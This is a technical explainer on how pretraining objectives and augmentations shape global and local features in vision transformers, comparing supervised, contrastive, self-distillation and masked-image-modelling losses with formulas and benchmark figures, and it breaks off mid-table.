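# How Pretraining Objectives and Augmentations Shape Global and Local Processing in Vision Transformers

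## Vision transformers and the meanings of "global" and "local"

A vision transformer is a neural network that splits an image into small squares and lets every square exchange information with every other square at every layer. Developers usually train one in two stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses a large collection of images and a general-purpose task, such as naming the object in a picture or filling in blanked-out squares. Users then adapt the network to a specific task, such as outlining pedestrians or estimating depth. Because the architecture puts few limits on how the network combines information, the pretraining task and the augmentations (the crops, colour changes and blends that developers apply to training images) largely determine whether the internal features describe the whole scene or the detail of each square. Researchers call these features "global" or "local",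 but they use the two words for several properties that do not always occur together.

### From image to tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer by adapting the transformer, a design from language processing, with as few changes as they could. The network cuts its input, usually a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. In general, an image of height H and width W yields N = HW/P² patches of side P.

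Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, three colour values per pixel. A learned matrix E turns them into a vector of fixed length D, the patch token. The network then adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that belongs to one place in the grid. It also puts one extra token at the front, the class token, which starts from a learned vector and corresponds to no place in the image. In the original design the classifier reads only this token, so supervised training pushes it to gather a summary of the picture. The input to the first layer is then a list of 197 vectors:

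$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x^1E;\ x^2E;\ \dots;\ x^{N}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Tokens exchange information through self-attention. From every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the token with a learned matrix. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key gives a score for how relevant j is to i. A softmax turns the scores for i into positive weights that sum to one, and token i receives the average of all the values under those weights:

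$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{SA}(z) = Av$$

Here D_h is the length of the query and key vectors. A token "attends to" another when it puts a large weight on it. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel and mixes their outputs with one more matrix. The common base-size model, ViT-B, has 86 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 heads each. Its D is 768, so each head works with vectors of length 64. For one image, the model computes 144 tables of 197 by 197 weights. ViT-L has 24 layers and 307 million parameters, and ViT-H has 32 layers and 632 million. A suffix gives the patch size, as in ViT-B/16.

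After attention comes a small two-layer network, the MLP, which works on each token separately. Both steps add their result to what was already there:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

MSA is the multi-head attention just described, and LN is a rescaling step. Because of the additions, each token passes through the network as a running sum, often called the residual stream. This gives the content of the token's own patch a direct route to the last layer, but later layers can outweigh that content.

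A convolutional network, the older standard for images, instead slides small filters over the image, often 3 by 3, so a unit in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels and a unit in the next on 5 by 5. Information from opposite corners can be combined only after many layers, or after the network has shrunk the image. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured which part of the input influences a unit at each depth. In ResNets, a widely used convolutional family, that region grew gradually. In vision transformers it became much more global about midway through the network, while the features still depended strongly on the token's own patch, an effect the team traced to the residual connections.

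Convolution also builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. A vision transformer has almost none of this built in. At the start of training, its position embeddings carry no information about which patches are adjacent, so the network has to learn it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this was a disadvantage with less training data. After training on ImageNet alone (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), their models were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of comparable size, and they overtook the ResNets only with much larger training sets.

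### Four properties behind two words

Take a photograph of a brown dog standing on a lawn, and follow the patch token for the dog's left ear.

In its simplest sense, "global" refers to reach, or how far across the image a token draws information. A token covering an animal's ear may draw mostly on the fur around it, or on the tail and the far edge of the lawn. Reach is usually measured by attention distance, the average distance between a token and the tokens it draws on, weighted by attention. It varies among heads in the same layer. In the supervised models of 2020, some heads in the lowest layers already attended across most of the image, while others attended mostly to nearby tokens.

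How far a token can attend does not determine what it ends up describing. In the last layer, the ear token may still encode a pointed brown ear with grass behind it, or it may encode "dog, outdoors" like the other tokens. Raghu and colleagues tested this on ViT-B/32 by training a linear classifier to predict the image's label from one patch token at a time. Single patch tokens did poorly in the standard model, whose training loss is applied to the class token. The researchers also trained a version that has no class token and averages all the patch tokens before classifying. In that version, a single patch token from the last layer did about as well as all of them pooled. Both versions had the same attention layers and could attend equally far, but they differed in where the loss was applied. The standard model's result is some evidence that its patch tokens stay tied to their locations,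 though strictly it shows only that a linear classifier could not extract the image's label from them.

A token can describe its own patch in two senses. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls these appearance and correspondence. Appearance is whether a linear decoder can recover the patch's colours, edges and texture from the token. Correspondence is whether the token can be matched to the same place in a different crop of the picture. A token could accurately record "brown, short fur" and still match a dog's flank as readily as its ear. The paper found that the same change of training objective mainly hurt correspondence in small models and appearance in the deep layers of large ones. A single score for "local information" would have hidden this difference.

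"Global" and "local" can also refer to spatial detail, meaning how quickly the features change from one patch to the next when the 196 patch tokens are arranged on their original grid. The pattern is low-frequency if all the dog tokens look alike and all the lawn tokens look alike, and it contains high frequencies if the features change with every fold and shadow of the coat. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured this with a Fourier transform of the features, and took low frequencies as a sign of shape and high frequencies as a sign of texture. However, frequency on the grid is at best an indirect measure of texture. The fastest alternation that a 14 by 14 grid can carry has a period of two patches, or 32 pixels, which is far wider than a dog's hairs, so texture inside a patch can affect the features only through the content of each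 token. The paper also added noise of different frequencies to the input images, which is a more direct way to test for shape and texture.

Finally, "global" can refer to the arrangement of an object's parts, such as a dog's ears being above its eyes, which a model may or may not depend on to recognise the object. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) built pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A pair counts as correct only if the model names both animals. A supervised ViT-B/16 with 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet got 23.6% of pairs right. A ViT-B/16 trained to match images with captions (SigLIP) got 77.8% right, although its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower, at 75.0%.

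The photograph of the dog shows how these properties can mix. If training hides one patch of lawn and the network has to predict its pixels, it may use grass from both edges of the picture. Its reach is then long, but the resulting token describes one small square in fine detail. BagNets, convolutional networks that Doshi and colleagues used as a control, are nearly the reverse. They classify an image by pooling evidence from windows at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The output, "dog", describes the whole image, but each piece of evidence comes from a single window. The 33-pixel version gets 61.3% on ImageNet and 5.5% on the anagram pairs.

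Being able to attend across the whole image does not guarantee sensitivity to the arrangement of its parts either. Without position embeddings, the attention weights depend only on what the tokens contain, and the class token receives a sum over all of them. Shuffling the image patches therefore leaves the class token unchanged, even though every token can attend to every other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained such a model. With a linear classifier fitted on five labelled images per class, it reached 61.4% on ImageNet, against 64.2% for the normal ViT-B/16, so most of the accuracy did not depend on patch position.

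### Measuring what the features contain

A pretrained network produces feature vectors that are hard to interpret by eye. Researchers therefore attach a simple component, called a readout, to the features and score it on labelled data. Most published comparisons use the same few readouts.

Nearest-neighbour classification (k-NN) needs no training. It finds the k training images whose feature vectors are most similar to the test image's and predicts their most common label. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) gives typical settings: cosine similarity, k of 10 or 20, and a central crop of 224 by 224 pixels. k-NN accuracy is higher when the feature vectors of images in the same class are already close together.

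A linear probe trains a linear classifier on the features while the pretrained weights stay frozen. The probe succeeds if flat boundaries in feature space separate the classes. Studies differ in which vector they give the probe. The 2026 paper just mentioned joins the class tokens of the last four layers for its small transformer, while *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) averages the patch tokens of the last layer. Attentive probing, a newer variant, learns how much weight to give each patch token before applying the linear classifier.

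Fine-tuning replaces the final classifier and then trains every weight in the network. This changes the features, so the score measures how good a starting point pretraining provided and is weaker evidence of what the features contained before fine-tuning.

Dense prediction requires an output at every position, so it tests the patch tokens. The standard case is semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a class such as "dog" or "grass". In the linear version, which *DINOv3* (2025) and many other papers use, one linear layer predicts a class from each frozen patch token. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), an average over classes. Each class's score is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the human label assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it. If the dog covers 10,000 pixels and the prediction labels 9,000 of them as dog, along with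 2,000 pixels of lawn, the dog's score is 9,000/12,000, or 75%. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) reports 53.5% for its own model on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, and a score 2.4 points higher for the largest DINOv3 model.

Segmentation, as that paper notes, rewards features that are similar within a region and change exactly at its border. It does not reward distinctions inside a region. Weng and colleagues give the example of a building whose windows are not marked in the human labels, so a network is not penalized for blurring windows into walls. Similarly, a network could confuse the ear and flank of the dog on the lawn and still score perfectly on "dog". Other dense tasks are stricter. In DAVIS video tracking, the program carries an object's outline from the first frame to later ones by matching patch tokens, so the tokens must distinguish two similar dogs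 that cross paths. Keypoint correspondence requires finding the same point, such as the tip of an ear, in pictures of two different animals. For depth estimation, *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) fits a linear layer on the patch tokens and reports the root mean square error, where lower is better.

### Keeping pretraining and readout apart

A published accuracy depends on both the pretrained network and the readout, so changing the readout can reverse the ranking of two networks. The best-known example is the comparison between contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two views of one image similar features, and masked image modelling, which trains it to predict hidden patches. Park and colleagues compared the two on ViT-B models and found contrastive learning ahead in linear probing and masked image modelling ahead after fine-tuning. *Stare at What You See* (2022)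 lists published linear-probing accuracies on ImageNet of 76.7% for MoCo v3 (contrastive) and 78.2% for DINO (self-distillation, a relative of contrastive learning), against 68.0% for the masked autoencoder MAE and 56.7% for both BEiT and SimMIM, two other masked image models.

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, offer an explanation. During pretraining, MAE passes its features to a separate decoder, which reconstructs the missing pixels and is later discarded. With a decoder of only one block, the last layers of the main network have to specialise in reconstruction, and linear probing of a ViT-L gave 65.5%. With eight blocks, the decoder did that specialised work instead, and linear probing accuracy rose to 73.5%. Fine-tuning accuracy was almost the same with either decoder, at 84.8% and 84.9%, because fine-tuning can adapt the specialised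 layers to a new task. When the team unfroze just the last block of the main network, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 81.0%. Much of what a classifier needs was evidently already in MAE's features, but not in a form that a linear classifier could use. MAE outperformed MoCo v3 under this partial tuning, after trailing it in linear probing.

Probe results also depend on which token the readout uses. MAE's pretraining loss does not require the class token to encode anything. *Beyond [cls]* (2024) found that this token attends mainly to itself and spreads the rest of its attention almost evenly over the patches, so a probe on the class token alone tests something close to a placeholder. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) argues more generally that probing one global vector understates the quality of models that encode information in their patch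 tokens, and recommends attentive probing for them.

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) ran several readouts on every layer of the same ViT-B/16 models, without fine-tuning for the tasks. The table gives each model's best score, with the layer that produced it in parentheses.

| Pretraining | ImageNet k-NN, class token (%) | DAVIS tracking, patch tokens (0 to 1) | Keypoint matching, patch tokens (%) |
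|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.79 (12) | 0.59 (8) | 28.56 (9) |
| DINO | 76.06 (12) | 0.60 (12) | 28.28 (9) |
| MoCo v3 | 71.59 (12) | 0.61 (11) | 25.85 (9) |
| MAE | 45.19 (12) | 0.54 (12) | 22.74 (11) |
| BEiT | 26.84 (8) | 0.58 (9) | 24.11 (8) |

BEiT appears very weak in the first column but is within two hundredths of DINO in the second. The supervised model is best at classification by a wide margin, but its best tracking features come from four layers before the last, so testing only the last layer would underrate it.

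MAE's 45% under k-NN is also far below its 68% under linear probing, whereas DINO's two figures differ by about two points. Feature scale may explain part of MAE's gap. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, compared readouts across 26 pretrained models and found that normalising the features first made little difference to some models and a large difference to others, especially masked image models. With normalised features, k-NN and linear probing ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.99), while full fine-tuning agreed least with the other readouts. Across the study's models, the choice between a ResNet and a transformer explained more of the contrast between linear probing and fine-tuning than the family of training objective did. Architecture cannot account for the reversal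 that Park and colleagues found, because they used a ViT-B for both objectives, but its effect here is a good reason to distrust comparisons that change the architecture along with the objective.

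## The training objectives and what each loss rewards

Training lowers a loss, a single number computed from some of the network's outputs. Outputs left out of this calculation can take any value without directly changing the loss. For instance, a supervised ViT-B/16 outputs 197 vectors from its last layer, but its loss is computed from only one of them. The vectors a loss uses, and what it compares them with, give a first indication of whether training favours a summary of the scene or a description of each patch.

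### Supervised classification

The network receives an augmented photograph, and a linear layer turns the final class token c into one score per class. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class y:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = -\log p_y, \qquad p_y = \frac{\exp(w_y^{\top}c)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k^{\top}c)}$$

The cross-entropy loss is 0.69 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 when that probability is 0.99. When Mixup or CutMix combines two images, the loss becomes a weighted sum of the losses for their two labels.

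This formula does not include the final patch tokens. Patch tokens affect the loss only through the class token's attention to them, so training shapes them to help predict the label. For the dog on the lawn, the network can discard the dog's pose, its place in the frame and the state of the grass without penalty, as long as the probability of the correct breed stays high. It may also keep these details, and it will use the lawn if lawns help to predict the breed in the training photographs. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron et al., 2021), which introduced DINO, criticised this kind of training because a label often reduces a rich image to one concept out of a few thousand.

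### Contrastive learning with MoCo v3

Contrastive learning replaces labels with the knowledge that two crops come from the same photograph. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Chen, Xie and He, 2021) presents MoCo v3, the standard version for vision transformers. MoCo v3 takes two random crops of each image, resizes both to 224 by 224 pixels, and alters each separately with flips, colour changes, conversion to greyscale, blur and solarization (inverting the bright pixels). The encoder being trained turns one crop into a vector q. A copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of the trained encoder's, turns the other crop into a vector k⁺. Both vectors start as class tokens and pass through small MLP heads, which developers discard after pretraining.

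The loss, InfoNCE, treats the match between q and k⁺ as a classification problem. The wrong answers are the vectors k⁻ that the averaged encoder produced for the other images in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MoCo}} = -\log p^{+}, \qquad p^{+} = \frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau}+\sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here s⁺ is the dot product of q and k⁺, and s_j is the dot product of q and the j-th wrong answer. All vectors have length one, so each dot product is a similarity between −1 and 1. The temperature τ is 0.2 and the batch holds 4,096 images. Suppose the two crops of the dog have similarity 1 to each other and 0 to each of the other 4,095 images. The numerator is then e⁵, or about 148, and the "probability" of the correct match is 148/(148 + 4,095), or only 3.5%. The loss is still 3.35, so even in this favourable case there is some pressure to push different images further apart. This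 includes two photographs of the same breed, because the formula doesn't account for which images show similar things.

To lower this loss, the class token must carry information that both crops share and that other photographs lack. Exact colour and the dog's position in the frame are poor candidates, because colour augmentation and cropping change them. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022) note in *Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* that cropping also means methods such as MoCo v3 tend to learn mainly from the central regions of the original images.

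Chen, Xie and He also trained a ViT-B without position embeddings. Linear probing accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.5% to 74.9%. They concluded that the model had made little use of position, and that an object's pose contributed relatively little to the learned features. When they replaced the class token with the average of the patch tokens and removed a normalisation layer, accuracy was 76.3%. The loss favours image-level information because it compares one vector per image, whether that vector comes from the class token or the patch average.

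### Self-distillation with DINO

DINO also compares crops, but it uses no negative examples. A student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network with the same architecture. Each network passes its class token through a projection head that outputs K scores, and a softmax turns these into a probability distribution. The K outputs work like classes that nobody defined in advance.

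For each photograph, the program makes two large crops of 224 by 224 pixels, which typically cover more than half of the image, and several small crops of 96 by 96 pixels, which cover less than half. The teacher receives only the large crops and the student receives all of them. The loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution for one crop and the student's distribution for a different crop, summed over all such pairs:

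$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = \sum_{x \in \{x^g_1, x^g_2\}} \ \sum_{x' \in V,\ x' \neq x} -P_t(x)^{\top} \log P_s(x')$$

Here V is the set of all crops and the two x^g are the large ones. With ten small crops there are 2 × 11 = 22 pairs, and in 20 of them the student's input is a small crop of 36 patches. One such crop might show the dog's ear and some grass, while the teacher's crop shows most of the dog. The student lowers the loss by predicting, from the ear, the teacher's output for the larger crop. A scar on the ear helps little with this unless it also changes the teacher's output. In Caron and colleagues' tests with a small transformer, adding ten small crops raised linear probing accuracy from 72.5% to 76.1%.

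The teacher receives no gradient. After every step its weights θ_t move slightly towards the student's weights θ_s:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$$

with λ rising from 0.996 to 1 over training. When Caron and colleagues simply copied the student into the teacher, training failed and k-NN accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. A teacher frozen at the previous epoch (one pass through the dataset) gave 66.6%, and the running average gave 72.8%. The averaged teacher was more accurate than the student throughout training, which the team attributed to the benefit of combining many versions of one model.

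DINO's loss doesn't push the outputs for different images apart, so the student and teacher could match perfectly by giving every image the same output. This failure is called collapse. DINO avoids it by sharpening and centring the teacher's scores, and an example with three outputs shows how these operations interact.

Suppose the student and teacher both compute the scores (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for their crops of the dog. Each network divides its scores by its own temperature before the softmax. The student's temperature is 0.1, and the teacher's rises from 0.04 to 0.07 over the first 30 epochs.

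| Network and temperature | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 0.1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Teacher, 0.07 | 0.771 | 0.185 | 0.044 |
| Teacher, 0.04 | 0.918 | 0.075 | 0.006 |

The scores are identical, but the lower temperature gives the teacher a more peaked distribution, an effect called sharpening. To match the bottom row, the student has to widen the gaps between its scores from 0.1 to 0.25. The running average then passes the wider gaps on to the teacher, whose targets become even sharper. If nothing counteracts this process, it can end with one output taking nearly all the probability for every image.

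Centring subtracts each output's running average over past batches from the teacher's score for that output. If the averages are (0.25, 0.10, 0.05), the dog's centred scores are (0.05, 0.10, 0.05), and at a temperature of 0.04 the teacher's probabilities become 0.18, 0.64 and 0.18. The target has moved to output 2 because output 1 is high for most images, while output 2 is unusually high for this one. If the teacher gave every image the same scores, the centred scores would all be zero and every target would assign one third to each output.

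Centring and sharpening therefore each lead to a different collapse when used alone. When Caron and colleagues removed centring, a single output dominated, and when they removed sharpening, the distribution became uniform. The outputs became constant in both cases. Training was stable when they used both operations. DINOv2, a larger successor, replaces centring with Sinkhorn–Knopp normalisation, which rescales the teacher's scores across the whole batch so that the outputs are used roughly equally. Weng and colleagues followed the same recipe in their experiments.

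DINO depends less on large batches than InfoNCE, which draws its negative examples from the batch. In short training runs without small crops, DINO's k-NN accuracy was 57.9% with batches of 128 images and 59.9% with batches of 1,024. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of DINO and its successors, describes DINO as tolerant of small batches and classifies it as discriminative but not contrastive.

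### Predicting hidden patches with BEiT and SimMIM

Masked image modelling adapts a method from language processing, in which a model learns by filling in missing words. Images have no fixed vocabulary, so developers first have to choose what the network should predict. *BEiT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) takes its prediction targets from an existing image tokenizer, a separate network that assigns each patch one of 8,192 codes. A decoder can approximately reconstruct the image from these codes.

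BEiT then hides about 40% of the patches, at most 75 out of 196. It hides them in rectangular blocks of at least 16 patches, so the patches in the middle of a block have no visible neighbours. A learned vector, the mask token, takes the place of each hidden patch, and all 196 positions pass through the transformer. At each hidden position i, a linear layer and a softmax predict the code z_i of the missing patch from the damaged image x̂:

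$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BEiT}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(z_i \mid \hat{x})$$

M is the set of hidden positions. The loss does not use the final vectors of the class token or the visible patches. The final vector at a hidden position in the dog's coat is used to predict only that patch's code. The loss therefore does not reward gathering the whole image into a single vector, or distinguishing between patches that have the same code.

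Bao and colleagues trained BEiT to predict codes because they expected pixel prediction to waste capacity on short-range dependencies and fine detail. Their comparison supported this. With 300 epochs of pretraining, predicting codes gave 82.86% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, while predicting pixels gave 81.04%, less than a network trained from scratch. Later experiments suggest the target is less decisive. When He and colleagues replaced MAE's pixels with the same kind of codes, fine-tuning accuracy was 85.3%, against 85.4% with normalised pixels. The pixel version of BEiT also depended heavily on the masking pattern. Its semantic segmentation score fell from 41.38 to 37.09 mIoU with scattered masked patches instead of blocks, probably because scattered gaps at a 40% masking ratio are too easy to fill from adjacent pixels.

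Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SimMIM*, showed that pixel prediction works well if the gaps are large enough. SimMIM also sends mask tokens through the backbone, but by default it hides squares of 32 by 32 pixels covering 60% of the image. A single linear layer predicts the raw colours, and the loss is the average absolute error over the hidden pixels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimMIM}} = \frac{1}{\Omega(x_M)}\,\lVert y_M - x_M \rVert_1$$

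where x_M holds the true values, y_M the predictions, and Ω(x_M) is their number. Xie and colleagues ran most of their tests on Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, so the exact figures may not carry over to a plain vision transformer. They measured the average distance from each hidden pixel to the nearest visible one and found that fine-tuning worked best when this distance was between about 10 and 20 pixels. At shorter distances the network can probably copy nearby colours, and at longer ones the task may become too hard.

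When they also required the network to reproduce the visible pixels, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.7%, although the reconstructions looked better. When they shrank the target to one sixteenth of its width and height, so that a single colour stood for each 16-by-16-pixel square, accuracy was 82.7%, almost the same as with full detail. For classification, at least, most of the benefit of pixel prediction evidently does not come from predicting fine texture.

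### Masked autoencoding, with numbers

MAE also predicts pixels, but it removes a random 75% of the patches from the encoder's input, leaving 49 of 196. The encoder, which users keep after pretraining, processes only these, so each of its attention matrices has about one sixteenth of the usual entries.

The decoder then receives all 196 positions: the 49 encoded patches and 147 copies of a mask token, each with a position embedding that identifies the gap. In the default design the decoder has eight layers and a width of 512, narrower than the encoder. At every hidden position it outputs the patch's 768 pixel values, so one image gives 147 × 768 = 112,896 numbers to predict. The loss is the mean squared error over these numbers:

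$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{147\cdot 768}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert_2^2$$

The decoder receives information about the picture only through the 49 encoded vectors. Together, though not individually, these vectors need to carry whatever helps to fill the gaps, such as the colour of the coat, the direction of an edge at a patch border, or the fact that the visible pieces belong to a dog facing left.

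Squared error also limits which details the network can usefully predict. Judging from the visible patches, a pixel in a hidden patch of lawn might be equally likely to be dark (0.2) or bright (0.8). Predicting 0.5 always gives a loss of 0.09, while guessing one of the two values gives a loss of 0 half the time and 0.36 otherwise, or 0.18 on average. The network therefore does best by predicting a blurred average. Under SimMIM's absolute error, every prediction between 0.2 and 0.8 has an average loss of 0.3, so guessing one of the two values is still no better than predicting 0.5. Neither loss rewards guessing individual blades of grass that the visible patches do not determine, but both reward predicting the average colour, the shading and the continuation of edges.

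He and colleagues varied the target to see how much such properties matter. In one version, they subtracted each patch's mean and divided by its standard deviation, which removes brightness and contrast but keeps the pattern inside the patch. For a ViT-L, this raised fine-tuning accuracy from 84.9% to 85.4% and linear probing accuracy from 73.5% to 73.9%. A target compressed with principal component analysis lowered fine-tuning accuracy to 84.6% and linear probing accuracy to 72.3%. The masking ratio had a much larger effect, changing linear probing accuracy by almost 20 points, from a low of 54.6% to 73.5% at the default ratio of 75%. The team argues that a high ratio prevents the network from simply extending nearby lines and textures, which forces it to use the structure of objects and scenes.

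MAE depends much less on augmentation than methods that compare crops do, because its random masks already make each training example different. With no augmentation, it reached 84.0% accuracy after fine-tuning. Adding colour changes to the usual random crops reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 84.3%.

### Why the location of the decoder matters

To predict hidden patches, a network has to build a useful description of the visible patches and convert it into the format of the target, either codes or pixels. BEiT and SimMIM have only a linear layer after the backbone, so the backbone has to do both. A mask token enters the first layer with only its position. By the last layer, it must hold a vector from which the linear layer can compute scores for 8,192 codes in BEiT, or the patch's colours in SimMIM. Anyone who reuses the backbone also gets these last layers, although part of what those layers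 learned does not help with tasks such as object recognition.

In MAE, most of the conversion of features into pixels happens in the decoder, which is discarded after pretraining. The evidence that this matters comes mainly from tests of frozen features. He and colleagues improved linear probing by using a deeper decoder. In BEiT, the best layer for linear probing was the ninth of 12 in the base model and the fourteenth of 24 in the large one, as expected if the later layers were turning features back into codes. Bao and colleagues explain BEiT's weak linear probing differently, saying that its training never gathers image-level features into a global vector. Both explanations could be true, but only the conversion of features into codes explains why accuracy falls towards the end of the network.

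Feeding mask tokens to the backbone can also reduce accuracy. When He and colleagues fed them to MAE's encoder and kept the decoder, linear probing accuracy fell from 73.5% to 59.6%, while fine-tuning accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.2%. They attribute the drops to training the encoder on inputs that are mostly mask tokens and then using it on complete images, which contain none.

Fine-tuning can repair much of either kind of damage, which is probably why the SimMIM experiments found no advantage in a larger prediction head. Replacing the linear layer with a head as large as the backbone lowered the training loss slightly but reduced fine-tuned accuracy from 82.8% to 82.5%. Xie and colleagues suspected that the larger head had absorbed capacity the backbone could have used. They did not test how the different heads affected linear probing, where He and colleagues found that a decoder helped.

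Chen, Ding and colleagues argue that MAE only partly separates encoding from reconstruction, because its decoder also updates the vectors of the visible patches and so may do some of the encoder's work. Their context autoencoder (CAE) adds a regressor between the encoder and the decoder. The regressor predicts feature vectors for the hidden patches from the encoder's output, which it leaves unchanged, and an extra loss keeps these predictions close to the vectors the encoder computes from the hidden patches. The decoder then works only from the predicted vectors. In published linear probing results for ViT-B, CAE scores 70.4% and MAE 68.0%. This difference is consistent with the argument, but it could also come from CAE's extra loss, different target or lower masking ratio.

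### Predicting a teacher's features with iBOT

BEiT's codes come from a fixed tokenizer, which Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *iBOT*, criticised for capturing mainly low-level detail. They replaced it with a DINO-style teacher that improves during training. As in DINO, the program makes two augmented large crops and compares class tokens across crops. It also hides blocks of patches in the student's large crops, while the teacher receives the same crops intact. At every hidden position, the student predicts the teacher's output distribution for that patch:

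$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = -\sum_{i \in M} P_t(u)_i^{\top} \log P_s(\hat{u})_i$$

Here u is the intact crop and û the masked one. If we replace the teacher's distribution with a fixed tokenizer's code, assigned probability one, the formula becomes BEiT's. Zhou and colleagues preferred a full distribution because a patch is usually more ambiguous than a word. A square of brown fur, for example, could belong to several animals. They added the patch loss to DINO's class-token loss with equal weight and used the same 8,192-output projection head for both kinds of token. They masked no patches half the time and between 10% and 50% of them otherwise, for an average of about 15%.

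iBOT applies a loss at individual patch positions, but that does not guarantee patch-level content. The teacher's patch token has already drawn on the rest of the crop through attention. If the teacher's tokens for the ear, the flank and the tail all say little more than "dog", the student can match them perfectly with a token that also lacks the difference between fur and skin. Weng and colleagues raise this point about all masked patch self-distillation: because the targets are learned features and not pixels, accurate prediction may favour consistent meaning over differences in appearance within a region. With pixel targets, the network cannot lower its loss by making the dog's ear and tail look alike.

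### Predicting features without comparing crops: I-JEPA

I-JEPA, which Assran and colleagues introduced in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), combines MAE's layout with learned targets and uses a single view of each image. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes the wider family as methods that predict in one direction, from the visible part of an image to the features of a missing part, unlike methods that treat two views symmetrically.

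The program selects four target blocks, each covering 15% to 20% of the image, or about 29 to 39 patches on a 14 by 14 grid. It also selects one context block covering at least 85% and removes from it everything that overlaps a target. The context encoder processes the patches that remain. A narrow transformer, the predictor, receives the encoder's output together with mask tokens for the positions in one target block, and predicts a feature vector for each. The targets come from a second encoder, a running average of the first, which processes the complete image. The loss adds up the squared distances between predicted vectors ŝ_j and target vectors s_j in each block B_i, and averages over the four blocks:

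$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{I-JEPA}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\ \sum_{j \in B_i} \lVert \hat{s}_j - s_j \rVert_2^2$$

The program takes the target blocks from the second encoder's output, not its input, so each target vector can contain information from the whole image. Assran and colleagues call this crucial for obtaining high-level targets.

MAE predicts pixels, so unpredictable detail, such as individual blades of grass, adds an error that no choice of weights can remove. I-JEPA predicts features instead, and training can remove the error by dropping that detail from the features. Assran and colleagues expected this to produce more semantic features, and I-JEPA outperformed MAE in linear probing, at 72.9% against 68.0% for ViT-B and 79.3% against 77.2% for ViT-H. It did so without the colour changes and paired crops that DINO depends on.

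The same freedom creates a risk of collapse, because features that carry no information are perfectly predictable. I-JEPA relies on the running average and the difference between its two branches to prevent this. Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, explored the range between MAE and I-JEPA by training small networks to predict different layers of the averaged encoder. In an I-JEPA setup, the best single target was the second layer for ViT-S and the sixth for ViT-B, and both beat the final layer that I-JEPA normally uses. In an MAE setup with randomly scattered masks, training collapsed completely when the target was the fourth layer or deeper. Switching to rectangular masks stabilised it. The effect of a target therefore depends on which patches the mask hides, so comparing loss formulas alone can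 mislead.

### What to expect from each loss

Park and colleagues describe contrastive learning as image-level supervision and masked image modelling as token-level supervision. The last column of the table extends that distinction to all eight methods. Its entries are expectations based on the form of each loss, and measurements of trained networks may not confirm them.

The token a loss is applied to may not determine whether the loss trains global or local processing. Losses on the class token also change the patch tokens, since the class token collects its information from them, and predicting a hidden patch can require recognising the object around it. When Xie and colleagues hid more than 90% of an object, SimMIM still predicted an object there. When they hid all of it, SimMIM filled the gap with background.

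| Method | Target | Outputs that enter the loss | Augmentations | Expected emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Human label | Class token | Optional in principle; usually crops, flips and often mixing | Image |
| MoCo v3 | Averaged encoder's vector for another crop, against those of other images | Class token | Essential: crops, flips, colour changes, greyscale, blur, solarization | Image |
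| DINO | Teacher's distribution for another crop | Class token | Essential: large and small crops, colour changes, blur, solarization | Image |
| BEiT | Code of the hidden patch | Backbone tokens at hidden positions | Crops, flips, colour changes | Patch |
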